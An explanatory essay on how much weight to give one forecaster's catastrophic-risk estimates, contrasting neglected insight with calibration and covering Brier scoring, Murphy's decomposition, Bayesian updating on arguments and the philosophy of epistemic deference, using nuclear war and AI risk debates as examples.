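# Neglected insight and good calibration: how much weight to give one forecaster's risk estimates

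## Two questions about a person who warns of a risk

The public usually hears warnings of rare disasters from individuals, such as a scientist or analyst who explains how a catastrophe could happen and estimates its probability. Listeners who cannot work through the subject themselves have to decide what to do with both the explanation and the number, which can differ a good deal in quality. Statisticians have ways of grading probabilities, and philosophers have long asked when to take another person's word, but the problem of crediting someone's argument while doubting their number took its present form in an online dispute about artificial intelligence.

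In *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* (June 2022), the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel urged people to study Eliezer Yudkowsky's arguments but to be wary of adopting his probabilities. Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had done the most to develop the case that AI with the wrong goals could kill everyone, and Yudkowsky had begun to write as though that outcome were virtually certain. One reader objected that Yudkowsky had raised the alarm when almost nobody else did, and that top academics had since taken an interest. The reader said this was a bit like being the first to take nuclear war seriously, five years before anyone started building bombs.

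Garfinkel answered with a nuclear example of his own. Suppose that in 2020 someone gives a 50% chance of full-scale nuclear war within the next five years. Russia then invades Ukraine, and most people raise their estimates, but to figures still closer to zero than to 50%. The early warner can fairly say that others have moved in their direction. Does that mean the warner judged the probability better than they did?

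Garfinkel did not think that an early warner's estimate was justified just because other people later moved toward it. People can move toward an estimate and still end up far from it, and they may be right to stop there. He thought some analysis would show that the early warner was overconfident, because probably nobody in 2020 had evidence or arguments good enough to justify 50%.

Real estimates from 2022 support him. Samotsvety, a team of generalist forecasters, put the chance of a nuclear exchange between Russia and NATO killing at least one person at 0.8% over the following year. J. Peter Scoblic, a nuclear specialist at the think tank New America, found the team too optimistic on several points and estimated about 1.25%. He put the yearly risk of a US-Russian nuclear war without the invasion at 0.65%, so by his estimates the invasion roughly doubled the danger. The imaginary warner's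 50%, spread evenly over five years, comes to about 13% a year. That is about ten times Scoblic's figure, and it is for a narrower event, a full-scale war rather than any exchange that kills at least one person.

The warner may still deserve credit for a neglected insight, meaning a sound and relevant consideration that most people judging the question had not taken into account. For example, Scoblic lists the collapse of most US-Russian arms control agreements among his reasons for thinking that the nuclear balance had grown less stable. An analyst who pressed that point in 2020 on colleagues who had stopped thinking about it would have supplied such an insight. Garfinkel allowed that his warner might have had insights like this, and that they would deserve serious reflection, but he denied that this made the warner well calibrated, or someone to defer to much more than to the people who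 moved.

### What the terms mean

A credence is the probability a person assigns to a claim. A risk estimate is a stated probability that a specified harm will occur by a specified date. Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the claims come true. For example, about 70% of the claims to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% probability come true.

Calibration is therefore a property of a set of forecasts, and strictly speaking a single 50% estimate is neither well nor badly calibrated. When Garfinkel doubts the early warner's calibration, he is judging the evidence behind the estimate. He supposes that if someone regularly said 50% on evidence as thin as what was available in 2020, far fewer than half of their predictions would come true.

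Deference means moving one's own view toward another person's because that person holds it, beyond what their stated reasons support. In *Deferring*, the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt (2022) gives the example of asking someone who knows a town where to get coffee. Deference comes in degrees. Someone who slightly prefers one job might take another because friends and family overwhelmingly recommend it, but might keep to their own choice if their preference were clear. Being persuaded by an argument is different, because the listener would accept the conclusion whoever made the argument.

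A person asked what they think might report either an independent impression or an all-things-considered view. An independent impression is what they would believe before adjusting for what others believe. It can draw on other people's reasons, but not on the mere fact that those people hold a belief. An all-things-considered view takes that fact into account too. Michael Aird gives his own case as an example in *Independent impressions* (2021). His independent impression is that an unrecoverable dystopia is plausibly more likely than human extinction. Few of the people who have thought hard about such risks seem to agree, so his all-things-considered view is closer to theirs, and he uses that view when choosing what to work on. He still sometimes reports his independent impression, because a community whose members only repeat their adjusted views can become too certain and too uniform.

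Both distinctions matter in the nuclear case. If the warner's 50% was an independent impression, the warner may have known that other informed people said 1%, and may have acted on a figure in between. A neighbour whose 2% already took everyone else's opinion into account was answering a different question, so comparing the two numbers is unfair to the warner.

It also matters why the others raised their estimates. If they were responding to the invasion, the change reflects new evidence about war. If they had started deferring to the warner, their agreement largely repeats the warner's own opinion and should not count as confirmation. Cotton-Barratt points out that when people do not know who is deferring to whom, they cannot tell how many of them reached a view independently.

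### Originality and reliability

Garfinkel drew the distinction most directly in an exchange with Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who thought the essay much too strong. Ngo ranked Yudkowsky among the best few thinkers in the world on a very difficult topic, and argued that anyone who breaks new ground will get some things wrong. Garfinkel replied that this conflated two questions. He did not dispute that Yudkowsky is an unusually innovative thinker, but that does not settle whether people should give his credences an unusual amount of weight. Ngo agreed that there was a good case for thinking Yudkowsky overconfident, but he cared less about the numbers.

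The two qualities may go together, since the person who first sees a danger has often thought about it for longer than anyone else. In reflections he posted after the discussion, Garfinkel accepts that, all else being equal, people should defer somewhat more to pioneers. But he doubts that the first person to take the laboratory-leak theory of covid seriously is now the most reliable judge of whether it is true. He says the same of whoever first developed the many-worlds theory of quantum mechanics, if that person were still alive.

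Garfinkel's reasons are partly psychological. Pioneers may grow attached to their theories. Sceptics who changed their minds have also given some evidence of open-mindedness, which pioneers may never have had a chance to give. His example is Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who publicly made light of AI risk, came to take it seriously, and then wrote an analysis of why he had been dismissive.

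A further reason has to do with selection, and it seems to me the weightiest.

A person who needs little evidence to reach a conclusion will reach it before people who need more, whether or not it is true. Being early to warn of a risk is therefore a weak sign of overconfidence, and the listener has to weigh that against the extra years the person has spent thinking about the risk.

A forecaster's influence does not settle how good their judgement is either. Garfinkel imagines that Yudkowsky had written all the same things but published none of them, and that a freak magnetic storm had planted the ideas in his would-be readers' brains. Yudkowsky would then have had no effect on the world, but his judgement would be just as good as it is now.

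The computer engineer Wei Dai made a similar distinction in 2025, in the comments on *The problem of graceful deference*. Dai suggested that Yudkowsky was good at explaining the strategic background to AI risk, and that people mistakenly deferred to him on strategy itself, which also requires finding all the crucial considerations and weighing them well. The post's author replied that explaining the background is strong evidence of being good at strategy. Both may be right. Skill at one task makes skill at the other more likely, so a listener with no other evidence should lean towards assuming the person has both, but a listener who has seen the person's overall judgements go wrong has further evidence to consider.

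### Four combinations

Insight and calibration both come in degrees, and a person may have either in one subject and lack it in another. Treating each as present or absent gives four cases.

A forecaster with both a neglected insight and good calibration is easy to deal with. The listener can learn the argument and move their own estimate toward the forecaster's. The only trap is counting the argument twice. A listener who has already raised their estimate because of the argument should move further only to the extent that the forecaster knows things the argument left out.

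Garfinkel's early warner has insight without calibration. The listener should check the warner's argument and use it to form their own estimate, giving little weight to the warner's figure. The essay *“Other people are wrong” vs “I am right”* is a first-person account of this problem. Its author looks back on several old opinions and finds that the arguments against other people's views were much better than the views the author held instead, and that the author had been overconfident about the details of ideas that rang true.

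The blogger Scott Alexander (2019), in *Rule Thinkers In, Not Out*, makes the best-known case for listening to such people. He imagines a black box that produces scientific hypotheses, half of them false and the other half true and as important as relativity. He argues that it would be the most valuable object in the world, and would still be worth having if only one hypothesis in a thousand were true, because scientists could test them. Physicists adopted Newton's theory of gravity and ignored the years of work he also did on Bible codes.

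The argument depends on testing the ideas, though, and nobody can test a 50% chance of nuclear war in a laboratory. Alexander's box therefore supports reading someone who warned early of a risk, but gives no reason to believe their estimate. Alexander also cautions that ninety-nine stupid ideas make it more likely that the hundredth has a flaw the reader has missed, and that readers who do not trust themselves to notice errors should stick to more conventional writers. One commenter had used the same argument for years to recommend an original but unreliable thinker, and had come to regret doing so without warnings. Alexander replied that he wished he had included more warnings himself.

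A forecaster can also be well calibrated without offering any new insight, by knowing little and being honest about how little. The listener should start from such a forecaster's number, at least on questions like those where the forecaster earned the reputation, but look elsewhere for an understanding of the danger. The listener can then revise the number if a sound argument turns up that the forecaster had not considered. Scoblic took this approach with the Samotsvety team, arguing that even well-calibrated generalists can benefit from subject expertise and questioning the team's assumptions about nuclear targeting and the lessons of past close calls.

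A person with neither quality gives the listener nothing to adopt, but to a casual observer looks just like the early warner. Both announce an alarming number before everyone else, and both can claim to have seen the danger coming if the world then grows more dangerous. To tell them apart, someone competent has to examine the argument in detail and check whether it holds.

### Events that happen once or never

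After a few hundred daily rain forecasts, listeners can check how often it rained when the forecaster gave a 70% chance. Catastrophes are too rare for this kind of check. People must also decide whether to move money or leave a city before the date in the forecast arrives, and nobody would survive to confirm a correct forecast of human extinction.

Waiting does not help much even when it is possible. The five years in Garfinkel's story are now over, and no full-scale nuclear war took place. That is only weak evidence against the 50% estimate, because events correctly given a 50% chance fail to happen half the time.

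Forecasters usually start from similar past events, but here there are hardly any. Scoblic stresses that nobody has ever fought a nuclear war, so there is no past frequency to start from, and he hedges his own figures heavily for that reason. With so little precedent, his estimates can differ widely from those of the Samotsvety team. Supposing that Russia and NATO had already exchanged nuclear fire, Samotsvety gave an 18% chance that a weapon would hit London, while Scoblic gave 65%. Most of that gap comes from disagreement over whether leaders could stop a nuclear war from escalating, which strategists have debated since the early Cold War with very little data.

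In one tournament, accuracy on questions with quick answers was little help in deciding whose estimates of long-run catastrophe to trust. The tournament, held in 2022, collected forecasts from 169 participants, including specialists in particular risks and superforecasters, who are generalists with outstanding records. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known outcomes, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that the correlations between accuracy on those questions and beliefs about long-run catastrophe were all close to zero. The specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion, with incentives to share their best arguments, neither group had materially changed the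 other's views.

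## What a forecasting score measures: calibration and information

Most methods for grading probabilities come from weather forecasting, where forecasters find out within a day or so whether it rained and then forecast again. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), Brier, of the US Weather Bureau, looked for a score that would not tempt forecasters to misstate their real opinion. He wrote that under existing schemes, forecasters often found it easier to predict how a forecast would affect their score than to predict the weather.

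For an event that either happens or does not, the Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Someone who gives rain a 70% chance scores 0.09 if it rains (0.3 squared) and 0.49 if it stays dry. A forecaster's overall score is the average over all their forecasts, and lower is better. Perfect foresight scores 0, and anyone who always says 50% scores 0.25. (Brier's own version also counted the squared error on "no rain", so his figures are twice as large.)

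Exaggeration does not pay under this rule. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70% can expect a score of 0.21 from saying so, and 0.30 from announcing 100%. In general, if an event has probability q and the forecaster says p, the expected score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster controls only the squared term, which is zero when p equals q. Statisticians call a score strictly proper when honest reporting is the only way to get the best expected result. In *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) credit Brier as the first to tackle the problem.

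### Murphy's decomposition

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split the Brier score into parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty.

To calculate them, sort the forecasts into groups that share the same stated probability. Suppose a group contains n of the forecaster's N forecasts, that the stated probability in that group is p, and that a fraction f of its events happen. Let b be the base rate, meaning the fraction of all N events that happen. Then, adding up over the groups,

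miscalibration = sum of (n/N) × (p − f)²

resolution = sum of (n/N) × (f − b)²

uncertainty = b × (1 − b).

Miscalibration is the gap between the probabilities a forecaster states and how often the events happen. Resolution is large when the forecasts put events that mostly happen in one group and events that mostly don't in another. It depends only on this sorting, because the stated probabilities don't appear in its formula. Uncertainty is greatest when half of the events happen. It depends on the events and not on the quality of the forecasts, as the meteorologists Zhu and Ebert point out, so comparing the raw scores of people who answered different questions can be badly misleading.

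The split follows from the formula for the expected score. Within a group, the average score is (p − f)² + f(1 − f). Averaged over the groups, the first term is miscalibration and the second is the part of the score that no choice of numbers can remove, which works out to uncertainty minus resolution.

Forecaster A gives each of 100 events a 20% chance, and 20 of them happen. A is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.160, but has told the listener nothing about which 20 to expect.

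Forecaster B gives 99% to 40 of the events, of which 16 happen, and 5% to the other 60, of which 4 happen. B scores 0.273, which is much worse than A's score and worse than the score from giving every event 50%.

| Forecaster | Miscalibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.1600 | 0.1600 |
| B, as stated | 0.1394 | 0.0267 | 0.1600 | 0.2727 |
| B, recalibrated | 0 | 0.0267 | 0.1600 | 0.1333 |

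Nearly all of B's miscalibration comes from the 99% forecasts, because only 40% of those events happened. But 40% is twice the base rate, and the events B thought unlikely happened at a third of the base rate. Of the 20 events that happened, 16 were among the 40 that B put at 99%, far more than luck would explain. B knew something that A did not, but the raw scores don't show this.

Someone who has seen this record can recalibrate B by treating "99%" as 40% and "5%" as 6.7%. B's score then falls to 0.133, clearly better than A's. Recalibration doesn't change A's score, because A's only number already matches the frequency. Anyone who wants to average several forecasters' estimates can recalibrate each forecaster first. Zhu and Ebert conclude more generally that statistical correction can always repair calibration in principle but cannot improve resolution.

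Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* shows that recalibration also gives a quick way to find Murphy's terms. Miscalibration is how much recalibrating improves the forecaster's score, and resolution is how much better the recalibrated forecasts score than the base rate. A forecaster therefore beats the base rate whenever their resolution exceeds their miscalibration. B would have beaten A with any figure from about 15% to 65% in place of the 99%.

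The sorting can be valuable even when the probabilities are in the wrong order. If B had given 5% to the 40 events and 99% to the 60, B's score would have been very poor, at 0.694, but the resolution would have been the same. A listener who knew B's record could have reversed the forecasts and done just as well with them.

Brier reported a milder case from 85 real rain forecasts. It rained on 7% of the occasions when the forecaster gave a chance below 20%, and on half of the occasions when he gave 80% or more. The frequency of rain rose steadily in between, so the forecaster could tell wetter days from drier ones, but he overstated the chance of rain. Brier said the forecaster should adjust his scale.

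### Why good calibration is not enough

Calibration requires very little knowledge. Forecaster A needs only the base rate, and could do without it given enough time. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster can guarantee good calibration in the long run, whatever happens, with a randomised procedure that uses only past forecasts and outcomes.

In *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020), Pohle extends Murphy's split to forecasts of quantities, and interprets calibration as freedom from systematic mistakes and resolution as information content. Pohle applied the split to inflation and growth forecasts from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters and found no sign of miscalibration. The forecasts were much less accurate for the next quarter than for the current one, entirely because they had less resolution. The next-quarter forecasts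 still clearly beat simple statistical benchmarks, which suggests that the next quarter is just hard to predict.

Low Brier scores are also easy to get on rare events. If one event in 100 happens, anyone who always says 0% scores 0.010. Exaggerating the risk also raises the score only slightly. Someone who kept giving 13%, the yearly equivalent of the early warner's 50%, to events that happen 1.25% of the time would add only 0.014 to their Brier score, about a tenth of what miscalibration added to B's. The logarithmic score, another strictly proper rule, is more sensitive to errors on rare events. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so the penalty for saying 0% about something that then happens is infinite.

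### Refinement

*On Comparing Probability Forecasters* (DeGroot and Fienberg, 1983) offers a way to compare how much well-calibrated forecasters know without relying on one particular score. One forecaster is at least as refined as another if a listener who heard only the first could imitate the second by randomly altering the forecasts, and the imitation would still be well calibrated. For example, the recalibrated B is more refined than A. Anyone can turn B's 40% and 6.7% into A's constant 20% by ignoring the difference between them, but nobody can get B's forecasts from A's. The least refined forecaster always states the base rate, and the most refined says only 0% or 100% and is always right.

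Often neither of two forecasters is more refined. Suppose again that 20 of 100 events happen. Forecaster C gives 0% to 50 events, none of which happens, and 40% to the other 50, of which 20 happen. Forecaster D gives 100% to 10 events, all of which happen, and 11% to the other 90, of which 10 happen. Both are well calibrated (D to within rounding). Only C can identify events that are certain not to happen, and only D can identify events that are certain to happen. D has the better Brier score, 0.089 against 0.120, but someone who wants to know which dangers they can safely ignore would learn more from C. Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data.

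DeGroot and Fienberg also show that every proper score splits into a part for calibration and a part for refinement. A listener with no knowledge of the weather can therefore outscore a miscalibrated forecaster, using only the forecaster's own statements and how often they come true. The listener replaces each number the forecaster announces with the observed frequency of the event on the occasions when the forecaster announced that number. Under a proper rule, this frequency has the best average score. The replacement improves the calibration part and leaves the refinement part unchanged. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) also shows that being better informed, in a sense that generalises DeGroot and Fienberg's, improves resolution.

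A more refined forecaster may still learn from a less refined one. Someone who watches only a barometer may predict rain better than someone who watches only the wind, but may improve further by asking about the wind. A person with a mediocre record can therefore have information that the best forecasters lack.

### Bias, information and noise

A forecaster may be miscalibrated because their estimates are consistently too high, or because their estimates swing in response to things that have no bearing on the outcome. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, built a statistical model to separate these faults from each other and from lack of knowledge.

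They explain it with a game in which someone tosses a fair coin twice and forecasters give the probability of two heads. Without more information, the right answer is 25%. A forecaster who learns the result of the first toss will say 0% after a tail and 50% after a head, and this variation reflects information. A forecaster who wrongly thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time will say 36%, and this error is bias. A forecaster who mistakes the result of an unrelated toss for that of the first will also say 0% half the time and 50% half the time, but this variation is noise.

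The informed and noisy forecasters use the same two numbers equally often, so a listener can tell them apart only by comparing their forecasts with the outcomes. The informed forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.125. The noisy forecaster's is 0.25, which is worse than the 0.1875 expected from always saying 25%. In Murphy's terms, the noisy forecaster has no resolution and is overconfident, because both numbers are too far from the base rate.

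In the full model, an event happens if the sum of all the signals bearing on it is positive. Each forecaster has an impression of that sum. Bias is the difference between the average impression and the average true sum, information is the covariance between the impression and the true sum, and noise is the remaining variation in the impression. The model uses an unbounded scale instead of probabilities because probabilities near 0% or 100% have so little room to vary that bias and noise are hard to separate.

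Satopää and colleagues applied the model to a forecasting tournament that the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of people answered questions such as whether Serbia would become an official candidate for EU membership by the end of 2011. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to a tutorial in probabilistic reasoning and some to teams. Each year they invited the top 2% to work together as superforecasters.

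Thirty days before the outcomes were known, untrained individuals had an average Brier score of 0.19 and superforecasters 0.08 on the same 140 questions. In the model, less noise accounts for an improvement equal to 23.5% of the untrained group's expected score, less bias for 15.0% and more information for 8.1%. About half of the superforecasters' advantage therefore came from less noise and only about a sixth from more information, although their information was estimated at 0.60, against 0.32 for the untrained group, on a scale where 1 is omniscience. The tutorial worked almost entirely by reducing noise, even though its designers had meant it to reduce bias.

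Satopää and colleagues conclude that "discipline may matter more than creativity here," whereas earlier accounts had stressed how superforecasters pick up subtle clues that others miss. If Satopää and colleagues are right, an excellent score is good evidence of steady judgement, but much weaker evidence that the forecaster has noticed something new. Someone with a neglected insight could also have a poor score because their judgement is erratic. However, the estimates describe groups, on questions that were open for six months at most, and the estimated noise may include systematic errors that the model doesn't represent. Superforecasters were also selected for consistently good scores, which noisy forecasters could hardly have achieved.

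The tournament also showed that a proper score does not always make people forecast honestly. About ten days before questions closed, the superforecasters became more biased than ordinary trained teams, pushing their forecasts too close to zero. Satopää and colleagues suspect that they were trying to come first. Someone who believes an event has a 5% chance but forecasts 0.5% scores slightly better each time such an event doesn't happen, and may win the tournament if none of the unlikely events occurs.

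Two forecasters can also reach the same score in different ways. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained five versions of one language model to forecast news events, rewarding each with a different strictly proper score. On 965 new questions, the version trained on the Brier score reached 0.1648 and the version trained on the logarithmic score reached 0.1653, down from 0.1861 before training. The Brier version had gained more information than the logarithmic version but had lost less noise. When they repeated the training of these two versions, the small difference in scores depended on the run, but the versions still differed in the same way on information and noise.

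### When there is only one estimate

Recalibrating B required grouping events by the probability B gave them and counting how many in each group had happened. Of the events to which B gave 99%, 40 had known outcomes, and 16 of those had happened. If B had never given the same probability twice, each group would have contained one event, and recalibration would have replaced each forecast with its outcome. B would then have had a perfect score, but the listener would have learned nothing about how to treat B's next forecast.

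Even 40 outcomes give only a rough estimate of the long-run frequency behind B's "99%", which could easily be 30% or 50%. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* points out that recalibrating on the same outcomes used for scoring overstates how much recalibration can help. A listener who applied the 40% and 6.7% to B's next 100 forecasts should therefore expect to score a little worse than 0.133.

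A single 99% estimate of human extinction provides no series of outcomes to count. A listener may suspect that it is like B's 99%, but cannot tell whether to treat it as 40%, 4% or 99%. The forecaster's record on other subjects may help, if it is long enough and the questions are similar enough. Satopää and colleagues consider it difficult, and arguably impossible, to separate bias from noise in a forecast of a single event. Their example is Nate Silver's 70% chance that Hillary Clinton would win the 2016 election, a number that nobody will ever know to have been right or wrong.

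The listener can still ask what the forecaster knows. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) gives an example in which this matters even though both forecasters are perfectly calibrated. Someone draws a coin at random from a basket holding a fair coin and a two-headed coin, and two people each see a toss of it land heads. Each correctly says there is a 2/3 chance that the coin is two-headed. A listener who hears both forecasts should also say 2/3 if they watched the same toss, but 4/5 if they watched different tosses. The forecasts are identical in both cases, so the listener has to ask what each person saw. With an extinction estimate, the answer is the forecaster's argument, which the listener can examine without waiting for any outcomes.

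## How a new argument should move a listener's probability

Suppose a listener gives full-scale nuclear war within five years a 1% chance. Garfinkel's early warner gives it 50% and offers an argument that the listener had never considered and that turns out to be sound. How much should the listener's estimate change?

Bayes' rule gives the answer most simply in odds, which compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false. A probability of 1% is the same as odds of 1:99. The rule is

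new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. If the warner's argument has a ratio of 10, the listener's odds go from 1:99 to 10:99, which is a probability of 10/109, or about 9%. Reaching 50% means reaching odds of 1:1, and from 1% that takes a ratio of 99.

The argument can therefore justify a ninefold rise in the listener's probability and still leave it at less than a fifth of the warner's figure, so a listener who stops at 9% has not dismissed the warner.

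A listener can give an argument a likelihood ratio because arguments usually point to facts, and the listener can ask how often those facts would turn up anyway. For example, the collapse of arms control agreements would have a ratio of 10 if it came before half of the five-year periods that contained a full-scale war and before one in twenty of those that did not. The second frequency limits how high the ratio can go. Even if arms control always collapsed before a war, a collapse before one peaceful period in twenty would cap the ratio at 20, which would move a listener from 1% to about 17%. To move the listener from 1% to 50%, the warning sign would have to appear before no more than one peaceful period in 99.

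Some arguments only show what follows from facts the listener already knew. Standard probability theory has trouble with these because it assumes that people have already seen every consequence of their beliefs. One solution is to treat the discovery of the argument as the evidence, and to ask how much more likely an argument this good was to exist if war was coming than if it wasn't.

### Where the warner's 50% could come from

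The warner may have given the argument the same weight as the listener did. A warner who started at 9%, or odds of about 1:10, and gave the argument a likelihood ratio of 10 would end up at about 50%. Their disagreement would then come entirely from the probabilities they held before hearing the argument.

| Starting probability | After an argument with a ratio of 10 | Ratio needed to reach 50% |
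|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 999 |
| 1% | 9% | 99 |
| 9% | 50% | 10 |
| 50% | 91% | 1 |

Forensic statisticians have studied this problem because jurors have to combine a scientist's evidence with everything else they know about a case. *The Influence of Validation Data on Logical and Scientific Interpretations* (2024) gives separate versions of Bayes' rule for the expert and the recipient, and stresses that the laws of probability don't determine anyone's starting odds. Even a recipient who defers entirely to the expert on the evidence multiplies their own starting odds by the expert's ratio. In the nuclear case, a listener who accepts the warner's ratio of 10 without question still ends at 9%.

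Some starting points are better than others, however. The warner's 9% over five years is about 1.9% a year. Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia* combines historical evidence, expert views and forecasts, and estimates 0.38% a year for a war between those two countries and 1.1% for any nuclear war. The first figure comes to 1.9% over five years, and since some exchanges would stop short of full-scale war, the listener's 1% looks reasonable. The warner has to explain a starting rate about five times the paper's US-Russia estimate. A good explanation would be a second argument, and if it also had a ratio of about 10, the two together would justify moving the listener from 1% to 50%. Without such an explanation, the listener has no reason to start from 9%.

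If a listener takes a starting probability from experts who already knew about the collapse of arms control, that figure includes it, and multiplying by 10 counts it twice. The full ratio applies only to an argument that the starting figure left out, so it matters whether an insight really was neglected.

### Does the argument replace the person?

Once the listener has taken the argument into account, they could still give weight to the warner's own estimate of 50%. The best-known case for ignoring that estimate comes from Yudkowsky himself, in his 2007 essay *Argument Screens Off Authority*. He imagines a famous geologist and a delinquent teenager who each make a surprising claim about rocks. If they merely assert it, people should trust the geologist far more. But if both give equally good technical arguments, and the references check out, the geologist keeps at best a minor advantage.

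Yudkowsky explains this with a causal chain. The truth of a claim tends to produce good arguments for it, and good arguments produce belief among experts. Someone who sees only the belief can reason back to the probable existence of good arguments, and from there to the truth. Someone who has the arguments already has no need of the belief:

P(truth | argument, expert's belief) = P(truth | argument).

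His everyday comparison is a sprinkler that runs for 10% of the night and makes the pavement slippery 90% of the time it is on. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the probability of slippery pavement at 9%. If they then see the sprinkler running, they should raise it to 90%, and the fact that it is night no longer affects the estimate.

The result holds only if the listener can follow the technical steps and the speaker has given the whole argument, including whatever they took from other authorities. Yudkowsky concedes that people never fully meet these conditions, because a good authority is more likely to know of any counterevidence and judging a step may require intuitions that took thirty years to form. He thinks a statement about Bayesian probability deserves slightly more credence from the physicist E. T. Jaynes than from himself. But he also holds that "algebra trumps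 authority," and says he once found a small error in one of Jaynes's books.

### More evidence, or better judgement of it

The philosopher Ned Hall, in *Two mistakes about credence and chance* (2004), distinguishes experts who have more evidence than the listener from experts who are better at weighing evidence. An argument conveys evidence much more easily than it conveys skill. A listener who has heard everything the warner knows may still have something to learn from the warner, but only if the warner is better at weighing evidence.

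Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, similarly separates deferring to a person's information from deferring to their judgement. A weather forecaster who is dead drunk may have excellent data and draw the wrong conclusions from it. A sober one may reason perfectly but not know that the listener has been secretly seeding the clouds. If she says 5%, the listener should not adopt that number but should ask what she would say if she knew about the seeding. In Elga's terms, the listener then treats her as a guru and not as an expert:

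expert: P(H | adviser has probabilities P′) = P′(H)

guru: P(H | adviser has probabilities P′) = P′(H | X),

where H is the claim and X is whatever the listener knows and the adviser doesn't.

Treating the warner as an expert in this sense would take the listener to 50%. A looser principle called Total Trust, which *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (2023) takes from Dorst and colleagues, would do the same. It requires only that someone who learns that the expert's estimate is at least some number move to at least that number. Elga thinks complete deference is rarely reasonable, since people rightly discount opinions outside a sensible range. For example, he would conclude that his forecaster was crazy if she predicted a rain of eggplants.

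Partial deference is easier to defend. A former official may have read classified reports that they cannot describe. Someone who has spent years on a problem has already tried the objections a listener will think of later, and knows which ones fail. They may also sense that a step is weak before they can say why. In *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, Garfinkel accepts a version of this argument. If he had ten hours to judge some application of nanotechnology, he would not want to ignore people who had already thought about it, because learning the chemistry and engineering himself would be a poor use of the time.

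The value of long experience depends on the subject. A geologist who misjudges a rock can usually find out, and thirty years of such corrections improve their judgment. Nobody has had that kind of practice with nuclear wars. Someone who spends thirty years thinking about them gains more arguments and more answers to objections, most of which they can write down.

How far an argument should move a listener also depends on the listener's own expertise. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) treats epistemic authority as a relation, so someone can be an authority for a beginner but not for a colleague. A beginner who cannot follow the warner's argument has the most reason to rely on someone else's judgment, but is also poorly equipped to tell whether the warner is the right person to rely on.

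A listener may follow every step and still think the argument weaker than the warner does. Suppose both started at 1%, and the warner rates the argument at 99 while the listener rates it at 10. The listener cannot treat the disagreement itself as proof that the warner has made a mistake. Elga asks the listener to set aside their own reasoning on the disputed question and consider how likely they would have thought the warner was to be right in such a disagreement. He imagines two friends who judge a long series of horse races. If each were entitled to be 70% confident of being right whenever they disagreed, each could conclude from the disagreements alone that they were the better judge, which is absurd.

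A listener who considered the warner an equally good judge of such arguments might settle on the geometric mean of the two ratios, about 31, and end at a probability of 24%. This large concession to the warner comes only from respect for the warner's judgement of the argument.

Elga also lets the listener take account of the circumstances, including how absurd the other person's answer looks. If two friends split the bill for a modest dinner and one gets $28 each while the other gets $280, the first may reasonably trust their own arithmetic. On complicated questions, people can also judge each other by their views on related issues, so in practice they will defer most to those who already agree with them on those issues. This answers the complaint that Elga's view would force everyone to suspend judgement on everything controversial. The answer is less reassuring when the listener learned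 their views on the related issues from the warner.

### Advisers and authorities

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to weigh an expert's word against one's own reasons. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, traces this view to Joseph Raz, who developed it for political authority, and Linda Zagzebski, who applied it to belief. On their account, an authority's testimony replaces the listener's other reasons, much as a red light settles whether a driver should stop. Lackey calls this the expert-as-authority model. She prefers to treat the expert as an adviser, whose testimony is evidence for the listener to weigh with everything else.

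Raz has a good argument for replacing one's own judgment with an authority's. Suppose someone knows that an authority makes fewer mistakes than they do, but follows it only when the extra weight they give it tips the balance. They make mistakes at the authority's rate when they follow it, but still at their own higher rate when they overrule it. Zagzebski adds evidence from experiments in which a green light flashes 75% of the time. Rats always bet on green and are right 75% of the time, while humans bet on green 75% of the time and are right only about 62.5% of the time.

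Lackey replies that a person could do as well as the rats by treating the authority's word as very strong evidence, without discarding any reasons. A person could do better still by following the authority except when certain that the authority is wrong, but noticing those exceptions requires the reasons that the authority's word was supposed to replace. She also points out that someone who relied only on an authority has no reasons left if trust collapses. A listener who took 50% on the warner's word would be in that position, but one who moved to 9% because of the argument would still have the argument and could stay at 9%.

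A simpler objection applies in the nuclear case. Raz's argument begins with a person who has identified a range of questions on which the authority errs less often than they do. Nobody has such a comparison for a catastrophe that has never happened.

*Preemptive Authority* defends the replacement view by replying that experts sometimes say outrageous things that are true. It argues that outrageousness alone is no reason to reject a judgement, and that the view leaves laypeople able to reject some outrageous judgements but not others. A correct early warning could easily sound outrageous, so the listener should not rule out 50% because it sounds outrageous. The objection to 50% was that the ratio needed to reach it was too high.

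Under Lackey's model, listeners who cannot tell which of two disagreeing experts is more reliable can still judge who explains the subject clearly, answers questions and listens to objections. In one of her examples, an oncologist tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer, but knows it only because a competent colleague told her, without details. The diagnosis is right, but Lackey thinks the oncologist should not flatly assert it, because she could not answer the patient's questions. An early warner may be an excellent adviser in this sense, but clear explanation only helps listeners choose whose arguments to study.

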